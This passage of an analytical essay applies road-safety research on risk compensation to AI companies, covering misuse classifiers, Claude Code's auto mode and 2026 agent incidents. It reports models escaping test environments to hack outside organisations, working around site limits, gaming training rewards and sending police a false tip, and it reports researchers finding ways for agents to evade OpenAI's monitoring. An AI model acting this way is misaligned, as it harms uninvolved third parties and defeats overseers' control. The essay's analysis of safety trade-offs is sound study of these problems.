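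Crash records covering many thousands of cars can show changes too small to detect in one taxi company's records. Evans and Gerrish studied two-vehicle crashes in five American states in 1992 and 1993. On wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, so the net change was close to zero. The increase in being hit from behind could happen without any recklessness, since a driver with ordinary brakes may not be able to stop as quickly as the car ahead. On dry roads, cars with antilock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving vehicle ahead, which looks more like risk compensation.

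In 1997, Farmer and colleagues found that General Motors cars with antilock brakes were in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but more that killed their own occupants, especially when a car rolled over or left the road. More reckless driving alone should have left people outside the car worse off, as in Peltzman's account. Perhaps drivers who could now steer during an emergency stop avoided hitting other people but ran off the road.

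Some drivers may also use the brakes badly. The British laboratory TRL found more accidents among older men and women in cars with antilock brakes, even among those who understood the system, and suggested that young men may be better able to press the pedal hard enough. An accident rate that does not fall is therefore poor evidence that drivers took more risks, unless researchers also observe how people drive.

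### Seat belts

Seat belts are a cleaner test, because a belt protects only the person who wears it. If belts make drivers less careful, deaths should rise among pedestrians and cyclists. In Britain, Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers after the seat-belt law of 1983, but 8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13% more among cyclists. They were cautious about blaming the law for the extra deaths, since other things could also have changed.

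*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, by Cohen and Einav, covers all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. States passed their laws in different years, so Cohen and Einav could compare each state before and after its law while allowing for nationwide changes. They also had data on belt use. They looked only at changes in belt use that came from the laws, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would make belts seem to cause deaths. With this correction, they found no significant rise in deaths among people outside cars as belt use increased.

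Even so, Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government expected. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and most versions of the analysis again showed no harm to others. A few versions did, particularly those that gave more weight to states with more people, so a modest offset remains possible.

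A rough calculation gives an upper limit on risk compensation. Before the laws, about 30% of people wore belts, and a law of this strict kind raised use by about 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's chance of death by 45%, as crash tests suggest, occupant deaths should fall by about 11%. They fell by 5 to 9%, so between a fifth and just over half of the expected gain is missing. Risk compensation may account for little of this shortfall. The people who obey a new law tend to be cautious drivers who were less likely to crash anyway, so their belts save fewer lives than average.

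Maheshri and Winston give riskier driving a larger role. They point out that crash tests and police reports suggest belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states suggest about 10%. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure is the effect on a person who puts on a belt and the second is the effect on a population in which only some people start wearing one. But they identify a real problem with police reports, which cover only crashes. Suppose belts cut the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, and drivers who wear them have 20% more crashes because they drive faster. Belts then cut these drivers' overall risk of death by only 34%, but the reports still show 45%.

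### Airbags

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, avoided that problem by including drivers who hadn't crashed. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when airbags and antilock brakes were still optional in many cars. About 270 switched to a car with airbags, and about as many switched to one with antilock brakes. Because cautious people were more likely to buy the equipment, the researchers modelled the choice of car and the chance of an accident together. They found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

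The study's own figures support a weaker conclusion. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of a visible injury by about 20%, which is what engineers had predicted if driving did not change. But the true effect could have been anything from a 69% cut to a 29% increase. The study had only 16 accidents with a visible or worse injury, and nobody measured the drivers' speed. Drivers may therefore have offset anywhere from none to all of the benefit.

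Insurance records are larger but raise other doubts. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner compared claims on car models before and after airbags became standard, and found that injury claims rose relative to other models. The effect appeared in two of the four years they studied. Harless and Hoffer later asked whether the effect came from rental cars in the data, whose drivers differ from owners.

### How much drivers usually give back

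The share of a safety gain that drivers offset varies from one measure to the next, so a single figure would mean little, and Vrolix's review of dozens of studies doesn't offer one. Road lighting is one of the better-understood cases. Norwegian researchers recorded the speed of 273,780 vehicles before and after lights went up on a stretch of road. Drivers sped up and reported paying less attention, but the researchers judged that the lights improved safety far more than the change in behaviour reduced it. Across many studies, lighting a dark road cuts injury accidents at night by about 28%, a figure that already includes the effect of drivers' responses.

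Painting a pedestrian crossing can make it more dangerous. In San Diego, about twice as many pedestrians were hit at marked crossings as at unmarked ones, relative to the number who crossed. The paint may have made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. A later study of 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked crossings found no difference on two-lane roads, but more accidents at marked crossings on busy roads with several lanes. The clearest way for a safety measure to backfire is to make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

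James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, proposed that people compensate more for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them directly, they gain something by taking more risk, and they are free to change what they do. Better brakes meet all four conditions, while a stronger door frame meets almost none.

### Motor racing

Racing drivers meet all of Hedlund's conditions. They know exactly what equipment they have, and a little more speed may win the race. Racing also avoids many of the problems with road statistics, because the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled and officials record every accident. Economists have therefore often used NASCAR, the American stock-car series, as a test case.

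Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, compared races before and after NASCAR introduced a head and neck restraint. Andrew Maness (on the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics, 2014) studied a later period that included softer track walls and a safer car design. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* covers Formula One at a time when drivers often died.

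| Study | Races | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel and Nesbit | NASCAR, 1972–1993 | 10% safer cars went with about 2% more reckless driving |
| Pope and Tollison | NASCAR, before and after the head and neck restraint | More accidents, and more danger to spectators and pit crews |
| Maness | 662 NASCAR races, 1994–2013 | 10% more safety went with up to 3.8% more recklessness |
| *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* | Formula One, 1963–1973 | Driver casualties did not change |

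The NASCAR studies are strong evidence that risk compensation exists, but the effect isn't large, even though Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* cites them as strong evidence that it is. If accidents rise in proportion to recklessness, a car that makes each accident 10% less harmful and leads to 2% more accidents still cuts injuries by about 8%, or about 7% with Maness's higher figure. Sobel told Insurance Journal (2007) that accidents had increased but total injuries had fallen. According to an account quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared after the head and neck restraint was introduced.

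Only the Formula One study found that drivers fully offset the safety gains, and it covers a single decade and few drivers. Two or three more deaths in one season could have changed the result.

Racers respond to safety equipment that ordinary drivers might forget because they are competing with one another. A commuter who covers 20 miles at 66 miles an hour instead of 60 saves less than two minutes. In a 500-mile race, a car that is 0.1% faster finishes half a mile ahead of an otherwise equal rival. In the terms used for the contest between developers, racing has high contest sharpness and commuting has almost none. A racer who holds back also falls behind rivals who use the same equipment to go faster.

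Safer equipment can prevent injuries, but a crash still usually ends a racer's chance of winning, which may be why drivers kept most of the safety benefit. The equipment did not protect spectators and pit crews, who, like Peltzman's pedestrians, bore part of the danger it created.

### Cars that partly drive themselves

When a car does some of the driving, lost attention is as much a danger as extra speed. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but early versions couldn't detect stationary vehicles. In a simulator study, drivers using the system reacted too late to a queue of stopped traffic and hit the queue more often than drivers without the system. In another, four of twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. On a closed track, eighteen drivers had to brake whenever the brake lights of the car ahead came on, and they responded in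 time about a third less often with the system running.

Maheshri and Winston distrust such experiments because nobody in a simulator can get hurt, but drivers on real roads behave in much the same way. A study published in 2020 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed volunteers who had new cars for a month. Those with a system that both steered and kept its distance from the car ahead were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The study was small and covered early systems, but it followed the same people throughout, so it could measure how their behavior changed as they came to trust the car.

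Better automation can cause more crashes if it makes drivers less attentive. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once every 1,000 miles, and an attentive driver fails to do so one time in 100. The car crashes once every 100,000 miles. A better system needs help only once every 10,000 miles, but its driver has stopped watching and fails one time in five, so the car crashes once every 50,000 miles. The better system lowers the crash rate only if the driver's failure rate rises less than tenfold.

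In 2024 the IIHS reported little evidence that partial automation, which steers and keeps a distance from the car ahead, prevented crashes beyond what simpler safety features already did. It had earlier found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. Emergency braking acts only when a crash is near, so drivers have little reason to change how they drive.

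Maheshri and Winston are more optimistic. They cite a 2025 study they did with a colleague, which relied on carmakers adding driver assistance to different versions of the same model at different times. Comparing otherwise identical vehicles, they found that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. That result doesn't conflict with the IIHS's doubts about systems that take over more of the driving, because driver assistance also includes emergency braking. Fully driverless taxis don't require anyone inside to pay attention.

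### From drivers to AI companies

In the road studies, even professional racing drivers rarely took enough extra risk to cancel out the benefit of a safer car, so there is no general rule that companies will cancel out every safety gain by taking more risk. An AI company may still offset more of its safety gains than drivers do.

A driver who speeds up because he has an airbag still risks injuring himself. When an AI agent deletes a stranger's files or helps somebody commit a crime, the external harm falls on people who had no say in how cautious the company was, and its managers are unhurt. The risk the company takes is therefore more like the one a driver poses to pedestrians than the one he poses to himself. Road safety research is less reassuring about that risk, since evidence of harm to pedestrians was weak after belt laws but stronger in racing, where drivers gained more from extra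 speed.

Companies also have more room to respond than commuters do. A commuter with better brakes still faces the same speed limit and traffic, so he can't drive much faster. An AI developer with a better safeguard can release a more capable model, give its agents access to more systems or sell to customers it used to turn away. The developer will probably also notice the safeguard, because it tests its own models, while a driver may never think about the airbag. On all of Hedlund's conditions, a company in a close contest is more like a racing driver than a commuter.

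Racers kept most of their safety gains because a crash puts a racer out of the race. That reason may not apply to an AI company, which can keep competing after its product harms outsiders unless customers leave, a court makes it pay or a regulator stops it. The evidence from racing suggests that most of the safety gain will survive where those penalties are strong. If they are weak, AI companies may behave more like the colliery owners who sent miners into more dangerous seams.

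Automated driving is the closer comparison for human review. A second AI system that blocks an agent's dangerous commands works like emergency braking, as long as the person in charge keeps working as before. An agent that does nearly everything and only occasionally asks for approval is more like a car that steers itself. A company can find out which comparison fits its system by measuring its reviewers' catch rate on the first day and again after a month of use.

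Logs of AI incidents have the same problem that Maheshri and Winston find in police reports. The logs contain only failures, so they can't show whether users hand over more work after a company adds a safeguard. To find out, the company also has to record how much work its systems do when nothing goes wrong.

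## What AI companies have done with cheaper safeguards and more reliable systems

Nobody can randomly assign safety improvements to AI companies, as researchers could assign better or worse brakes to Munich taxi drivers. The evidence comes from a few cases in which a safeguard became cheaper or a system more reliable, and outsiders could see what the company did next. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

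### Training from human feedback

To train a model from human feedback, a company asks people to compare the model's answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the company then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, as a first step toward AI that does what people intend. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

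The training made the model less likely to give offensive or dangerous answers and better at following instructions. Some people in AI safety concluded that their own field had given the industry what it needed to sell chatbots.

Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have a basic method working, and that companies would have adopted RLHF before long anyway. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

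A commenter thought the effect was far larger, arguing that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that human feedback was mostly responsible, because it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. Christiano replied that people liked ChatGPT because it was easy to access and built for conversation, and because few of them had noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

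Christiano and the commenter were closer to agreement about the effect of the extra investment. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The commenter still expected the extra money to matter perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly to building AGI.

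Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. A commenter outside the company, guessing at how Microsoft had trained the model, argued that it had used the next best method after human feedback and that the result was "economically unviable". If both claims are right, human feedback was needed to make the chatbot a viable product.

Whether this was risk compensation depends on why no company had released a popular chatbot earlier. If companies feared what their chatbots might say, human feedback removed a reason to hold back, and they used the safety gain to reach more people. The commenter took this view, calling controversial answers the biggest problem with previous attempts. The opposing view in the same exchange was that earlier models were simply much weaker than the one behind ChatGPT. In that case, companies had not been holding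 back, and better models would have led to a popular chatbot anyway.

As another commenter pointed out, Christiano's appeal to inevitability also applies to the benefits. If companies would have adopted human feedback regardless, his work added little safety. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, but that is true of the harm as well. Neither side denied that the method made models more useful. They disagreed about how much and how soon, and one product launch isn't enough evidence to settle that.

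### Safeguards against misuse

Some AI companies run a separate model, called a classifier, that reads a chatbot's conversations and blocks dangerous exchanges. Anthropic built one to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Running a classifier takes extra computing power, and the system wrongly refuses some harmless questions.

| Version | Extra computing power | Harmless questions refused because of it |
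|---|---|---|
| Prototype | High | Many |
| First full version, February 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Second generation, 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

Anthropic described the prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and the figures come from its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Wrongful refusals fell from about 3,800 per million harmless questions with the first version to 500 with the second. A company switching from the first version to the second could serve about 22% more conversations on the same hardware. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic measured refusals and computing power on different models.

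Most of the saving came from running the more expensive check only on suspicious conversations. Related research at Anthropic had found that using a smaller model as a filter added about 25% to running costs, and that reusing calculations the chatbot had already made could cut this sharply. In the 2026 system, a check that reuses these calculations screens every conversation at almost no extra cost and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. If the stronger classifier would add 36% to running costs when run on every conversation, for example, it would add about 1% when run on only 3% of them.

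Anthropic used part of this gain for safety by choosing a stronger classifier that reads questions and answers together. That classifier would have needed 50% more computing power if it had read every conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the system as more robust than the old one while needing far less computing power. But Anthropic didn't test how much protection it could get by continuing to use a quarter more computing power on this safeguard. Most of the saving went to lower costs and fewer refusals.

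The most important release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, came before the cost of safeguards fell. Anthropic launched the model with its stricter protections against weapons misuse, including classifiers. It had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, and described this as a precaution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers the tests it ran before release under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for more capable models. Under that policy, having a good enough safeguard helped make the release possible, even at the higher cost.

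If the classifiers had not been ready, Anthropic might have delayed Opus 4, changed its policy or judged the danger differently. Because they were ready, we can't know which it would have done. By 2026 the company was also using classifiers against hacking. It made models with these classifiers, such as Claude Fable 5, generally available, but offered a version without them, Claude Mythos 5, only to selected partners. The classifiers therefore allowed Anthropic to sell a capable model more widely.

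### Coding agents that stop asking

Long before Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, users were turning off the approval prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between user messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic infers that people move from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. About 32% of interruptions supplied technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

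The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026. The growth was smooth across new model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause, and users' trust probably grew too. But the study included only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was a heavy user from the start and may have been keener on automatic approval than the average newcomer.

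According to Anthropic, by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with every permission check switched off. Almost half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Auto mode therefore replaced a mixture of disabled checks and approvals from users tired of prompts.

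Anthropic changed its advice as it extended auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August the company made it the default for several subscription plans and stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing power. It now recommended checking actions by hand for high-stakes changes to live systems. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps.

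Anthropic had some grounds for the change. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

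That comparison leaves out how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work.

Total harm also depends on how much people use coding agents. A study by Anthropic found that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. None of these figures measures how many dangerous actions got through each week before and after the change, so they can't show whether total harm fell.

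### Taxis without safety drivers

Developers of driverless cars used to put a safety driver in each test car to take over when the software made a mistake. Google, whose project later became Waymo, found that people do this job badly. In 2013 it let employees travel in cars that drove themselves on motorways, and cameras showed them napping and using their phones. Google then stopped pursuing a car that needed human supervision and concentrated on a fully driverless one.

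In 2017, Uber cut the number of operators in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one, although the cars still needed supervision. In March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at her phone.

Waymo began driving on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the front seat in 2017 and opened the service to the public in 2020. A taxi company saves a lot by removing safety drivers, because it pays their wages on every mile. Waymo later reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which suggests that removing its safety drivers wasn't reckless. But that comparison doesn't show how the same cars would have done with an attentive person on board.

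The record also provides little evidence about deaths. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had two or three deaths over Waymo's 220 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a 7% chance of no deaths.

Waymo used its growing reliability to expand to more cities and, in November 2025, to begin carrying the public on motorways in three areas. Its injury reduction stayed at 82% between two recent updates. If the newer routes were harder, better software may have offset the extra difficulty, which would be a form of risk compensation. If they were no harder, the cars' safety had levelled off. The combined figure is consistent with either explanation.

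Waymo's cars still need human support. When a car can't determine something, such as whether a lane is closed, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers but does not steer. Crews on the road deal with cars that get stuck. This takes far fewer people than one driver per car, but many cars may need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and so many cars requested confirmation that the answers came late and some cars blocked traffic.

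A single crash led to the end of the taxi business at Cruise, Waymo's main American rival. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which struck her and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

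### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, announced in July 2026, was a public failure of the same kind, this time involving AI agents. During a test, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the sealed environment meant to contain them, then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the breach led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluations. The company found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the networks of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and had turned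 off their usual safeguards against hacking for the test.

Anthropic later judged the misbehaviour narrow, because the models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide evidence and in some cases tried to stop. It thought similar behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. But when its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them.

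The table lists the main steps toward caution that Anthropic took in 2026, mostly from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| When | What Anthropic did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| February | Undid three days of training on one model | The model was learning to game its rewards |
| April | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Flawed tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them |
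| From April | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features | Its models and internal agents had outgrown its defences |
| August | Paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and the riskier training tasks for several weeks | The July incidents |
| October | Cut off live internet access for internal evaluations | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |

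*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use. Fortune reported that in July one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip came before the August measures, so the October disclosure is not good evidence that those measures failed.

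OpenAI also extended its safeguards. In October the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes a three-week test by two outside researchers. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) when the test began. The same month, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitored every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

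### Incidents compared with cheaper techniques

Anthropic's behaviour gives some support to the thermostat analogy, in which visible failures prompt more safety work. The company reviewed its past tests because of a rival's failure, and the pauses followed within weeks. But Anthropic took three of the five steps in the table before July because its own staff saw problems, which suggests that a company can put more into safety without a public disaster.

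Every step in the table reduced performance in some way. Anthropic shipped fewer features, delayed some training and gave up tests that needed the live web. The more efficient techniques improved performance. Teams that adopted auto mode submitted more code, and the second classifier freed computing power. Incidents seem to make a company give up more performance for safety, while better techniques let it avoid that loss. A company has commercial reasons to keep the better techniques permanently, but equally strong reasons to drop the changes it made after an incident once attention moves on.

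Anthropic paused its hacking tests and most of its training because of the incident. It was able to restart them after building a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Trammell predicts this pattern for a developer that is holding back. But the tests restarted with more protection than before, so not all of the gain went into speed.

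After an incident, companies also tend to work on whatever has just failed. Anthropic acknowledges that its large security effort in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and evaluations were the first thing it fixed after July. Cheaper techniques create a similar bias because companies adopt them where they save the most money or annoyance. Neither past incidents nor potential savings are a reliable guide to the largest remaining risk, which may have caused no incident and have no cheap remedy.

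### Calls to slow down

After the incidents, many employees and some leaders of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of pacing. In the first, a single company chooses safety over speed when they conflict, as Anthropic did in August. In the second, the industry agrees on ways to prevent a race, which Anthropic says requires government involvement and rules that outsiders can verify. On 31 August it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the second kind as soon as possible.

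Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued for pacing AI development in September. He also asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies on 18 September, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

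These statements are weaker evidence of restraint than the pauses, because a leader would make them whether worried about the danger or simply hoping that rivals would slow down too. The game theory of pacing suggests that either kind of leader could be sincere, since a firm can gain from a joint slowdown but lose from slowing alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies had slowed or paused some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping."

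### Drift in the other direction

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to accept more danger over time without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. By the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe.

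Barkett and colleagues find four causes of such drift in the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they see all four at AI companies. Companies under pressure to deliver treat safety checks as obstacles, and they take past success as proof of safety. Warnings get lost between departments, and regulators come to depend on the firms they oversee. Such drift differs from risk compensation because the company takes more risk when nothing has gone wrong yet, even if its system has not become any safer.

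When disasters are rare, a company's past success is weak evidence that its release process is safe. If each new model release carried a 10% chance of disaster, a company would still get through ten releases without one about 35% of the time.

Two details in Anthropic's account of its summer fit the theory. Its monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic also blames the July incidents on its models' tendency to explain away evidence that a situation was real and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had described both faults in the reports it published with earlier models. It had recorded the warning signs, as the shuttle engineers had, and continued to release models.

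The comparison has limits. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so their cases show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. A company that publishes a fault and still releases the model may have correctly judged the fault to be minor. Anthropic's freeze in April was the opposite of drift, because the company stopped work to fix problems before they caused a public incident. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the training tasks it was using and restored them only after repairs.

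Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators whose access doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. METR has tested OpenAI's monitoring, and Anthropic plans to have METR review the summer's incidents, but both arrangements require the company's consent.
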